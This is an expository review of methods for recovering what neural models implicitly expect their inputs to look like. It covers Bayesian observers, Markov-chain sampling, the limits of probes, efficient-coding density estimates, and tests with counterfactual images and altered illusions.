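# Recovering What a Neural Model Expects Its Inputs to Look Like

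## What it means for a model to expect an input

A neural network's answer to a question about a picture or a sentence depends on the input and on which inputs the network implicitly treats as likely. Statisticians call these background probabilities a prior because they apply before any evidence comes in. A network "expects" something only in the sense that it gives some possibilities more probability than others.

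The idea is older in the study of human vision. In *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, Seriès and Seitz review evidence that people interpret shading as though light came from above, and motion as though slow movement were more common than fast. Both assumptions are usually right. They affect what people see mostly when a stimulus (whatever an experimenter shows an observer) is faint or ambiguous, and it then produces an illusion that a clear stimulus would not.

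Most of the interest in measuring the priors of artificial models comes from auditing. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) study multimodal models, which take images as well as text, and note that such models are increasingly used to screen people and moderate pictures of them. A model might associate a trustworthy face with a particular hairline or ethnicity even if its answers to direct questions don't reveal the association. Measuring the prior doesn't show whether such an association changes who gets a job interview, but it can give an auditor a reason to check.

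### One reading, two answers

Suppose two observers, A and B, look at a faint line and report how far it tilts from vertical. Their readings scatter around the true tilt with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and this time both get a reading of 20 degrees.

A's prior centres on 0 degrees, also with a standard deviation of 10, so A expects most lines to be close to vertical. B has a flat prior and treats every tilt as equally likely. A reports 10 degrees and B reports 20.

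The arithmetic is a weighted average. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, write it out for what they call a static Bayesian observer:

estimate = (τx × reading + τp × prior mean) / (τx + τp)

Here τ stands for precision, which is one divided by the variance, τx for the precision of the measurement and τp for that of the prior. A's measurement and A's prior are equally precise, so A's estimate falls halfway between 20 and 0. A flat prior has a precision of zero, which leaves B with the bare reading. If the line were fainter and the noise had a standard deviation of 20, A would report 4 and B would still report 20. (A would also report 4 if the noise stayed at 10 and A's prior narrowed to 5, which is an early hint that behaviour alone may not pin a prior down.)

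Observers A and B encode the line as the same measurement and differ only in what they expected.

The weighted average is a special case of Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d:

p(h|d) = p(d|h) × p(h) / p(d)

In words, a hypothesis is credible after the data to the extent that it was credible beforehand, p(h), and that it would have made the data likely, p(d|h). The factor p(d|h) is the likelihood. The denominator p(d) adds up the same product over every hypothesis, so that the final probabilities sum to one. Three candidate tilts are enough to show the rule at work on the reading of 20 degrees. The likelihood and A's prior appear here relative to their highest values:

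| Candidate tilt | Likelihood | A's prior | Product for A | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10° | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 20° | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

For A the compromise at 10 degrees wins, because neither the reading nor the prior rules it out. For B the likelihood decides alone.

Real visual systems may not separate encoding from expectation so neatly. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* models human observers whose encoding of orientation is tuned to how often each orientation occurs around them. Such an observer's encoding carries information about the prior, but A and B show that an encoding need not do so in general.

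### Three distributions with one name

In the tilt case, the unknown quantity was a property of the stimulus, so the prior over hypotheses and the prior over stimuli were the same. The two usually differ, and researchers have used the word "prior" for at least three different objects.

| Distribution | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior over inputs, p(x) | How probable is this input, before the observer sees anything? | Vertical edges are more probable than slanted ones |
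| Concept-conditional distribution, p(x\|c) | Given the concept, how probable is this input? | A lemon is more probably yellow than blue |
| Prior over hypotheses, p(h) | How probable is this explanation or quantity, before any data? | A man more probably lives to 80 than to 110 |

One well-measured p(x) comes from human vision. Seriès and Seitz describe work which found that people's judgments of uncertain orientations were biased towards horizontal and vertical, and that these two orientations were also the most common in photographs.

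The concept-conditional distribution comes from theories of categories. Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, point out that almost all formal models of human categorisation amount to treating a category as a probability distribution over objects. They asked people about stick-figure giraffes, horses, cats and dogs. A figure with a very long neck is highly probable given "giraffe" but improbable among animals at large, so p(x|c) can be high where p(x) is low. Calculating p(x) also requires knowing how common each concept is, because p(x) is the sum of p(x|c) over all concepts, weighted by their frequency. For example, a complete account of what colour a model expects lemons to be doesn't include how often it expects lemons.

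Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, illustrate the prior p(h) with a man's lifespan. Someone tells GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the current age of a random man and asks how long he will live. If the chance of meeting him is the same at every age of his life, then the probability of meeting him at 30 is 1 in 80 if he will die at 80 and 1 in 120 if he will die at 120, a ratio of only 1.5 to 1. Nearly all of the reason to prefer 80 as the answer therefore comes from the prior. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, had earlier asked people similar questions about lifespans and the box-office takings of films.

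A hypothesis can be a concept rather than a number. In the number game, a player sees a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judges which others belong. After 2, 8 and 16, the concept might be a rule, such as "powers of two", or an interval, such as "numbers below 20". *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) fits a single parameter, for both people and language models, to measure how strongly each favours rules over intervals before seeing any examples. That preference is a p(h) because it concerns concepts, whereas p(x) would concern the numbers themselves.

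The distributions need separate labels because findings about one do not carry over to another. Cherep and colleagues define a prior as the distribution over stimuli that a model implicitly expects, which sounds like p(x). But in each experiment they name a target, such as "trustworthy", and recover the images that fit it, so the result is p(x|c). For example, a model that links trustworthiness with smiling does not necessarily expect faces in general to smile.

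### Why counting the training data is not enough

One shortcut would be to measure the training data instead of examining the model, assuming that a network expects what it has seen. A similar assumption holds for human vision in the cases researchers have been able to check. Besides the match for orientation, Seriès and Seitz cite a study of the edge of the visual field, where scenes mostly stream outwards as a person moves forward. People often see stationary objects in that region as drifting outwards, as expected if their prior reflects that experience.

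Counting how often a sentence occurs quickly fails as a way to estimate its probability. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) compares an odd but grammatical sentence about a park pond full of Diet Coke with a jumble of half-words. Probably neither has ever occurred in a sample of English, so both have a count of zero, but most speakers would call the pond sentence far more probable. A language model therefore has to generalise beyond the counts in its training data, and it can do this badly.

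LeBrun and colleagues measured how far a language model's probabilities are from the true ones. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a GPT-2 network on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute. They then trained new networks on a million sentences from this source and compared the probabilities on 500,000 fresh ones. Some of the new networks had the same architecture as the source, which should have made the task easy. The new networks gave the fresh sentences too little probability, especially the rarer ones, and gave garbled sequences too much. More training data reduced the shortfall but didn't remove it. The experiment shows that a network can reproduce its training sentences almost perfectly and still have the wrong p(x), though these networks are small by current standards and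 the error may well differ in size in today's models.

Later training can move the prior much further. After a commercial model learns to predict text, its developers usually post-train it, adjusting it with example answers and ratings of its own answers. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 20,000 stories using prompts as simple as "Write a story". About half the stories contained a lighthouse. The name "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 in a collection of contemporary novels.

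One of the four models, OLMo 3, has public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look there for the source of the pattern. Even among the stories in its post-training data, "Elias" appeared only 52.7 times per million words, and fewer than 4% of those stories contained any of the eleven words that marked the pattern. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, and so towards whatever harmless material is left, but they did not test this. The rate of 2,428 pools all four models, while the training data belong to only one. That rate should also be compared with the stories in the data rather than with all the text, because the models were asked for stories. The gap is more than fortyfold, which is large enough to remain meaningful despite both limitations.

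The drift also occurs outside fiction. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reviews evidence that common methods of training on human ratings concentrate probability on a single viewpoint instead of reproducing the spread of preferences in the data.

### Which models have a prior over inputs

Some models define p(x) explicitly. An autoregressive language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as an opening, "cat" 0.01 after "The", and "sat" 0.2 after "The cat", then "The cat sat" has a probability of 0.0001. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can compute this explicit prior for any text.

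An image classifier takes a picture x and returns the probability of each label c, p(c|x). It does not return p(x), the probability of the picture itself. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" will give them probabilities that sum to 100% whether the picture is a sharp photograph of a cat or a screen of static. The joint probability of a picture and a label is p(c|x) × p(x), and the classifier determines only p(c|x), so its outputs are compatible with any p(x).

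Most chat models that accept images have no p(x) for pictures, even though they look like language models. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. An encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, which enter the model's input stream beside the text. During training, the developers leave the image positions out of the loss, the error score that training reduces, so the model never has to predict them. It learns the probability of the answer given the image and the prompt, which gives it an explicit prior over text but none over images. *Autoregressive Semantic Visual Reconstruction Helps VLMs Understand Better* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) also describes supervision on text alone as typical of such models, and *VIVAS* (2026) argues that this training reduces images to "passive conditions" and wastes fine visual detail.

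*Youtu-VL* (2026) describes one exception, a model that converts images into discrete tokens and learns to predict them just as it predicts words. But a loss on image tokens does not by itself produce a p(x). Wang and colleagues train their model to reconstruct the tokens of an image whose features it already has as input, which is a different task from estimating how likely that image was to occur. Youtu-VL also places the image in the model's context in another form, so whether its predictions amount to a prior over images depends on how much of the image the model can access when making each prediction.

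### Implicit priors

Researchers usually explain what it means for a classifier or an image-reading chat model to expect certain images by treating the model as if it were an ideal observer. The model's implicit prior is the distribution over images that an ideal observer would need to behave as the model does.

A researcher can also reason in reverse, from Observer A's answers to its prior. Suppose the researcher knows the noise level and sees that A turns a reading of 20 into 10, 40 into 20 and −10 into −5. A prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10 accounts for all three answers. The researcher can attribute that prior to A even if A contains no list of probabilities.

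Studies of people use the same approach but involve more modelling choices. As Seriès and Seitz describe it, the researcher chooses models of the sensory noise and the response noise, a mathematical form for the prior, and a rule for how serious each error is, then adjusts the parameters until the simulated observer's answers match the person's. The resulting prior depends on the other choices.

Ma and colleagues applied the approach to nine language models, which estimated quantities such as the ratio of two line lengths or the position of a marker on a line. In one of the line-length experiments, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick pulled its answers towards the middle of the range, as people do and as A does. But a model that shrank every answer towards some fixed number, without using probabilities, would produce the same straight-line pattern. Ma and colleagues therefore put more weight on whether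 the pull towards the prior grows when they blur the images, as it should in a Bayesian observer.

Their set-up also shows that an implicit prior can depend on the situation as much as on the model. Each question came with a record of the earlier trials, and Ma and colleagues attribute the behaviour they observed to that record. Seriès and Seitz similarly distinguish people's structural expectations, which apply to nearly every scene, from contextual ones, which instructions or recent events can create quickly. For a chat model, the context is the prompt and the conversation so far, so a prior measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

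Given a concept, a model's choices between inputs can substitute for probability estimates. If a model picks face 1 over face 2 as the more trustworthy three times out of four, it behaves like an observer for whom face 1 is three times as probable given the concept. Sampling chains driven by choices rely on this correspondence, but it doesn't always hold. A model that usually preferred face 1 to face 2, face 2 to face 3, and face 3 to face 1 would have no implicit prior in this sense, because no set of probabilities could match all three preferences.

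### Markov chains and how to check them

Many methods for recovering a prior draw samples from it instead of expressing it as a formula. They generate these samples with a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which each state depends only on the one before.

Suppose a chain has two states, yellow and green. At each step, it moves from yellow to green with probability 0.1 and from green to yellow with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays where it is. If the chain starts at green, the probability that it is at yellow is 30% after one step, 48% after two, 59% after three and just under 75% after ten. If it starts at yellow, that probability falls from 100% towards the same 75%. With 75% at yellow and 25% at green, moves in the two directions are equally likely, because 10% of 75% and 30% of 25% are both 7.5%, so the probabilities stop changing. This is the chain's stationary distribution.

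This is useful because a researcher can often design the steps so that the stationary distribution is one nobody knows how to write down. Zhu and Griffiths built a chain whose stationary distribution is GPT-4's prior over lifespans, if GPT-4 reasons approximately as a Bayesian. Once the chain has settled, the states it visits serve as samples from that prior.

Researchers discard the early states as burn-in because they reflect where the chain started. Ten steps would be plenty for the two-colour chain. With real models, nobody knows the right number in advance, and a slow chain can look settled before it is. Dividing both switching probabilities in the example by a hundred leaves the stationary distribution at 75 to 25, but a chain that starts at green will then typically stay there for hundreds of steps.

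The standard precaution is to run several chains from different starting points and see whether they agree. R-hat puts a number on the agreement. For long chains it is roughly

R-hat = √((W + V) / W)

where W is the average variance within a chain and V is the variance between the chains' averages. Score yellow as 1 and green as 0. If one chain spends 70% of its time at yellow and another 80%, W is 0.185, V is 0.005 and R-hat is about 1.01. If two slow chains spend 5% and 95% of their time there, R-hat is about 3.1. Cherep and colleagues report how many of their measurements exceed 1.1, a strict threshold, and how many exceed 1.5, a lenient one.

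Chains can have a low R-hat without having settled, because they may all be stuck in the same place. Starting them far apart makes this less likely. In an experiment where people chose between drawings of fish, Sanborn and Griffiths started three chains for each person, at a short, a medium and a tall fish, and used the data only if every chain crossed another. They discarded the results of eight people whose chains did not meet this requirement.

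## Why decoding a model's activations does not reveal its expectations

Sampling chains take many queries, so a researcher who has a model's weights might examine its activations instead, usually with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property of an input from those activations. Probes are good for finding out what a layer encodes about its inputs but poorly suited to finding out which inputs or answers the model treats as likely, and making a probe more accurate does not help with this.

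### What a probe's score means

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image model encodes the colour of fruit. The researcher labels pictures of fruit by colour, runs them through the model without changing its weights, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the labels from those activations alone. If the classifier is right for 95% of new pictures, the researcher can conclude that a classifier of that kind can decode colour from that layer in similar pictures.

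The conclusion has to be that narrow because a probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model and its training data, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method.

Decoding also depends on only part of the model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a network as two successive functions. The first turns the input into the activations at some layer, and the second turns those activations into the output. A probe on that layer uses the first function but replaces the second with its own classifier. If a model's expectations enter in the second function, the probe does not detect them.

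### Two models with one hidden layer

Two classifiers that label pictures "cat" or "dog" could have identical hidden layers. For each picture, the layer yields a score, the log of how many times more likely the picture would be if it showed a cat than if it showed a dog. On clear photographs, every cat scores well above zero and every dog well below.

The models differ in a single number. Each adds a constant, its output bias, to the score before converting the total into a probability:

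log odds of "cat" = score from the hidden layer + output bias

This is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, with the likelihoods in the score and the prior odds in the bias. The first model learned from 90 cat pictures for every 10 dog pictures, some of them blurred, so its best bias is log 9, or about 2.2. The second learned from equal numbers and has a bias of 0.

| Picture | Score from the hidden layer | Probability of "cat", 90:10 model | Probability of "cat", 50:50 model |
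|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 6 | 99.97% | 99.75% |
| Clear dog | −6 | 2.2% | 0.25% |
| Blur that fits both equally | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Blur that looks slightly more like a dog | −1 | 77% | 27% |

The models agree about clear photographs and give opposite answers to the last picture. But every picture produces the same hidden activations in both models, so any probe gets the same training data and the same score on both. Probing the final output doesn't help either, because the two outputs differ by a constant 2.2, which a probe that fits its own constant will absorb.

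The probe's prior comes from the researcher's choice of data. If 90% of the researcher's pictures are cats, a probe on either model will tend to learn a bias towards "cat", and if half are cats, it won't. Belinkov describes training a probe as a way of estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which the activations reduce uncertainty about the label. When the layer separates the classes perfectly, the activations remove all of the uncertainty, so the estimate equals the initial uncertainty in the researcher's mix of labels. That is 1 bit for a 50:50 mix and 0.47 bits for a 90:10 mix, whichever model is probed.

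The output bias is a prior over hypotheses, p(h), but it also affects the implied prior over inputs. If both models associate the same pictures with each animal, cat pictures are nine times as common as dog pictures under the 90:10 model's implied prior.

Real language models contain something similar. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) reports that in BERT and GPT-2, two early models, a bias parameter in the last block raises the probability of common words and lowers that of rare ones. Weakening this bias makes GPT-2's text more varied but still fluent, so this part of the model's expectations can be at least partly separated from the rest. A probe on an earlier layer would not detect the bias's effect.

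How a representation affects behaviour depends partly on the procedure that uses it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates this with a map of Toronto. A traveller who aligns the map's compass rose with a real compass will find the way, but one who aligns it backwards will reliably get lost with the same map.

### Stricter probes

A probe with enough capacity can memorise its training labels, and its score then reflects the probe more than the layer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, still presents it. The researcher trains a second probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtracts its accuracy from the first probe's. The difference is the first probe's selectivity. If the first probe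 scores 97% on the real labels and the second scores 70% on the random ones, the selectivity is 27 points.

High selectivity makes it safer to say that a layer encodes a property. It doesn't help with the cat and dog models, whose selectivities would be equal because both accuracies come from the same activations.

A model may make little use of a property that a probe can decode from its activations. Belinkov describes experiments in which removing decodable properties, such as parts of speech, from a language model's activations didn't necessarily make its predictions much worse. Probing is also a poor way to discover an expectation that nobody suspected, because the researcher has to name the property in advance.

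Comparing probe scores doesn't reveal which features matter most, either. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) decoded the speaker's identity from a speech model with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but caution that the two figures are not on the same scale. They propose an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from known features. The researcher leaves out each feature in turn and measures how much worse the prediction becomes. This puts the features on a common scale, but it measures how strongly each one shapes the activations for a chosen set of recordings. A feature can shape them strongly whether the model treats it as common or rare.

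*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) adds heavy noise to a layer's activations and still recovers the entire input. Even full recovery shows what the layer retains about the input, but not how probable the input was.

### An accurate encoding and a biased answer

In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's answers can depart from its own encoding. They used a picture with a short line rising at 23.5 degrees inside a circle at the lower left, and a column of 11 dots down the right edge. The line would hit the top dot if it continued, but the picture doesn't show the continuation, so an observer has to imagine it.

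Watanabe and colleagues asked 131 people and five models which dot the line would hit, once counting from the top and once from the bottom. Each model answered each question 60 times. When counting from the top, only six people answered correctly, and the models did so in 2 of 299 usable trials. The last column of the table converts the answer counted from the bottom into a count from the top, so an observer with one particular dot in mind would have the same number in the first and last columns.

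| Observer | Average answer, counting from the top | Average answer, counting from the bottom | Second answer as a count from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 5.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 6.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 7.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 8.03 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 9.52 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 7.00 |

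The models were probably not repeating something they had read about this illusion. In a separate test, four models never named it in 80 attempts, though the three commercial ones usually recognised famous illusions.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B has public weights, so Watanabe and colleagues could also examine its vision encoder. They trained linear probes on 68 similar pictures with lines at 17 angles. The probes recovered the angle to within about 2 degrees on average and the correct dot to within 0.6 or 0.7 of a dot. The model's answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top and 5.6 when it counted from the bottom, six to eight times the probes' error.

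The ratio makes the model look slightly worse than it should. The probes were trained on correct answers, and their errors are averaged over many pictures. The model's answers all concern one picture, whose correct dot is at the end of the column, so every mistake must go in the same direction. Still, the encoder preserves the angle too well to explain a miss of four or five dots by itself.

Watanabe and colleagues then looked for where the right answer disappears. They applied the model's final output step to the activations at each of the language model's 64 layers, a technique called the logit lens, to find the most probable digit at each layer. When the model continued "The line would hit the", the digit 1 led in the middle layers, with a probability of 40 to 50%. By the last layer it had fallen to 4%, and 5 led with 29%. This suggests that later layers overwrite a correct answer, but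 it's weaker evidence than the probes, because counting starts at 1 and a default towards 1 would give the same result. Watanabe and colleagues recommend that future experiments use pictures whose correct dot is in the middle of the column, which would help to distinguish a correct answer from a default.

So the model encodes the angle accurately but answers as if it didn't. A prior could explain this gap. People's expectations favour horizontal and vertical lines, and a model with a similar prior would treat the line as flatter than it is and choose too low a dot. But the same error could come from imitating human descriptions of pictures, which is the explanation Watanabe and colleagues prefer, or from poor extrapolation or a tendency to answer with middling numbers. Telling Qwen to ignore any prior knowledge lowered its average answer only from 5.45 to 5.20, which is consistent with all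 of these explanations.

The two ways of counting give some reason to doubt that a prior over angles is the whole story. Such a prior would change which dot the line seems to hit, but that dot should be the same from whichever end the count starts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose roughly the fourth dot from the top in one count and the eighth from the top in the other. At least part of its error must come from how it counts or picks a number. (A picture that contradicts expectations, such as a blue lemon, could expose a similar gap between encoding and answer.)

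### Traces of frequency in the activations

The cat and dog example puts the whole prior in the output bias, and someone who favours decoding could object that real networks don't do this. Training frequencies also affect the representations, and a researcher might be able to infer the prior from those effects.

A network's activations do reflect how common different features were in its training images. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed striped patches to three networks trained to recognise objects, and measured how much each layer's activations changed when the stripes turned slightly. The activations changed most when the stripes were near horizontal or vertical, the most common orientations in photographs. Networks with random weights lacked this pattern. Networks trained on photographs rotated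 by 45 degrees became more sensitive to diagonals, though they kept some extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical because of their architecture. Architecture should matter less for colour, and shifting the hue of all the training images produced a matching shift in the network's sensitivity to hue.

Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to how networks learn. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, improves a network in many small steps, and the network learns common features first. Training usually ends before the network has learned rare features equally well.

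Inferring a prior from sensitivity requires a formula that links the two, and efficient coding theory provides one. It holds that a system with limited resources should devote most of them to the most frequent stimuli. Percentile ranks work this way. If people's heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, one extra centimetre moves a person of average height up by almost 6 percentiles, but moves someone 21 centimetres taller than average up by less than a tenth of a percentile. The slope of the conversion from height to percentile is the density of people at that height, so anyone who knew that a system stored heights as percentiles could recover the distribution of heights from the slopes.

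Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, give the general relation as

√J(θ) ∝ p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the frequency of a stimulus value θ, such as an orientation, and J(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the activations distinguish θ from nearby values. *Shared visual illusions between humans and artificial neural networks* (Benjamin, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) reported this relation for orientation in the early layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier.

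Suppose a researcher measures J as 9 for horizontal lines and 1 for diagonal ones. By the formula, the network's prior makes horizontal lines three times as probable as diagonal ones. If J were instead proportional to p, the same measurement would mean they were nine times as probable. The measurement doesn't show which rule the network follows, so the researcher has to assume one.

There are good reasons to doubt that one rule fits every network. Jeon and colleagues derive their rule from an assumption about how sensory systems allocate resources. Their own network, which squeezes each image into five numbers, learned to encode common orientations more precisely. But they note that in a network without such a bottleneck, this pattern can flatten once training fully converges. Similarly, according to the mathematics in the 2022 study, a simple linear network that learns to reproduce its input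 would encode rare and common features equally well after unlimited training. Two networks trained on the same images could therefore differ in sensitivity only because one trained for longer.

A network's task also affects which features it over-represents. Benjamin and colleagues warned in 2019 that a network whose task depended on angles near 45 degrees would over-represent those angles even if they were rare. They also expected the relation between frequency and representation to break down for complex features closer to the identity of objects. An auditor would be studying such features when asking what a model expects a trustworthy face to look like.

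### Networks with a known prior

Quax, Bosch and colleagues (2021) could check how a prior appears inside a network because they chose the prior themselves. In *Population codes of prior knowledge learned through environmental regularities*, they trained small networks with 200 hidden units. In one task, the networks sorted noisy stimuli into two classes, with the first class making up between 25% and 75% of the stimuli. Their answers closely matched those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The prior shifted the hidden units' biases so that units favouring the more common class became easier to activate, but it did not change the average weights. Unlike in the cat and dog models, the prior also altered the hidden activations, and more units fired in response to the more common class.

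In a second task, the networks estimated a continuous value, and the prior had the opposite effect on activity. A narrower prior, which concentrates probability on the central values, led to fewer active units. Someone who concluded from the first task that more activity means a more probable stimulus could easily have misread the results of the second.

The units' tuning curves, which plot each unit's response against the value of the stimulus, are also easy to misread. Quax and colleagues found that the steepest points of the curves followed the prior, as efficient coding predicts. The peaks clustered on either side of the most probable value, although a popular hypothesis places them at that value. The researchers could tell which feature of the curves to trust only because they already knew the prior.

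### Reading the density of whole images

*Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tries to get p(x) out of an encoder by extending the percentile argument from one dimension to entire images. The encoders it studies, called JEPAs (joint-embedding predictive architectures), are trained to give two altered versions of the same picture similar activations while keeping the activations of different pictures spread out. To spread them evenly, the encoder has to stretch the crowded regions of image space and compress the sparse ones, much as percentiles do with heights. The amount of stretching around a picture should then indicate how densely the training images fill that region. Balestriero and colleagues calculate the stretching from the encoder's derivatives, by adding up the logarithms of the factors by which small changes to the picture grow or shrink in the activations.

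On artificial data with a known density, this score's correlation with the true log-probability ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. In encoders trained on photographs, galaxy images scored well below ordinary photographs.

That is impressive for networks that never learned to output a probability for an image, but it again depends on an assumed link. The derivation requires that training has fully minimised the loss and that the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. When several images produce identical activations, the theory does not determine their relative probabilities. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026), which uses the score to steer an image generator towards rare images, notes that the exact calculation often takes too much computation in practice.

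Even a perfect score would estimate the density of the encoder's training images, which may differ from what a complete model expects. Two chat models that shared an encoder would have identical scores, even if later training had given them different expectations. The cat and dog models have identical probe results for the same reason.

A model's expectations still come from its weights, because the weights determine the probability it gives every possible answer to a given input. Anyone could open the 90:10 model and read its prior, log 9, from the weights. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which of the billions of parameters to look at or how their effects combine, but running the model combines them correctly. For the blurred picture, one classifier gave 90% and the other 50%, which revealed the difference between them without access to their activations.

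## What a fixed set of test stimuli can show

Researchers can study a model's expectations by running it instead of searching its weights, but they still have to choose the inputs. The simplest choice is a fixed stimulus set, a list of test inputs that stays the same regardless of the model's outputs. Such a set is good for detecting an expectation that somebody already suspects, but much worse for mapping a whole prior, mostly because that would take too many stimuli.

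### Pictures that contradict common knowledge

If a model is shown a dog with five legs and answers that it has four, the answer probably comes partly from what the model has learned about dogs. Vo, Dang and colleagues built most of the 1,392-image test in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025) on this principle. They gave 91 animals an extra leg, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed single pieces from chessboards. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", because earlier tests had often put the misleading fact in the question.

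Five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the test images their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual fact. One of the seven tasks raises that average because it consists of yes/no questions about optical illusions, where a guess is right half the time. Accuracy averaged about 11% on the other six tasks, and 2% on the animals. GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested later, reached 30.72%.

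More recent models still make the same kind of error. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) paired 554 altered pictures with normal versions and tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. When the models were wrong, they gave the usual count 77% of the time. Poor counting alone would scatter the errors across the three wrong answers to each question, so only about a third would land on the usual count.

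Optical illusions allow a similar test. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large discs surround one and small discs surround the other. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) alters 27 classic illusions so that the correct answer changes, for example by making the two circles differ in size. A model that has only learned the textbook answer will do well on the originals and badly on the altered versions. GPT-5's score fell from 91.72% to 4.45%. A model that guessed consistently would score about 50%, so GPT-5's result suggests a strong preference for the original illusion's answer.

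In all these tests the researchers decided in advance what a model would expect. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead finds each model's own expectation by asking every question first without the picture, then again with it. The prior-answer rate is the share of questions on which the model repeats its first answer, among those where that answer is wrong for the picture. The 4,500 questions concern scenes that are rare but possible, such as a square watermelon. The rate was 26.01% for GPT-5.5 and 42.67% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

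Asking the question blind, without the picture, is a worthwhile precaution. Different models gave the same blind answer less than 80% of the time, and models could answer more than 15% of the items in older tests correctly without the picture.

Ma, Zhuang and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem. They found common beliefs to which a model gave more than 90% probability, generated sentences describing true exceptions, and trained the model on those sentences. Qwen3-VL-8B's prior-answer rate fell from 42.67% to 35.09%, and its accuracy on the same questions rose from 51.29% to 59.01%. A competing method, which penalises answers that the model would give to an empty image, lowered the rate further, to 32.05%. But it also raised the number of questions the model got right without the picture from 147 to 385, so the model had partly changed its guesses. Training on the sentences raised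 that number only to 154.

### Stored knowledge, visual expectation or weak vision

A model that reports four legs in a picture of a five-legged dog may be repeating a fact it learned from text. It may also expect pictures of dogs to have a certain shape, or it may be unable to make out the fifth leg.

Weak vision is the easiest of these to check, because a researcher can pose the same visual problem without the familiar subject. Sun, Li and colleagues did this by removing the parts of each figure that cause the illusion. In the Ebbinghaus case, that leaves two circles on their own. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

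| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Plain figure, original | Plain figure, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41 | 14.07 | 74.48 | 10.72 |

GPT-5 was right about roughly half of the altered plain figures but almost none of the altered illusions, so the familiar surroundings must affect its answers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed on nearly all the altered figures of both kinds, so its errors on illusions are weak evidence of what it expects.

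Sun, Li and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on the altered versions by 63.97 points. They take this as a sign that GPT-5 can see the difference once it stops relying on memory. But accuracy on the originals fell by 84.30 points, so average accuracy across the two conditions fell by about 10 points. This looks more like GPT-5 switching its default answer from "same" to "different" than seeing better.

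A model can also recognise a figure and repeat what people say about it. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on new drawings of 25 illusions, with several controls. Reversing the surroundings should move the effect to the other side in many of the illusions, and removing the surroundings should eliminate it. Some plain figures contained a real difference of 10%, which Sonnet detected at least 99% of the time.

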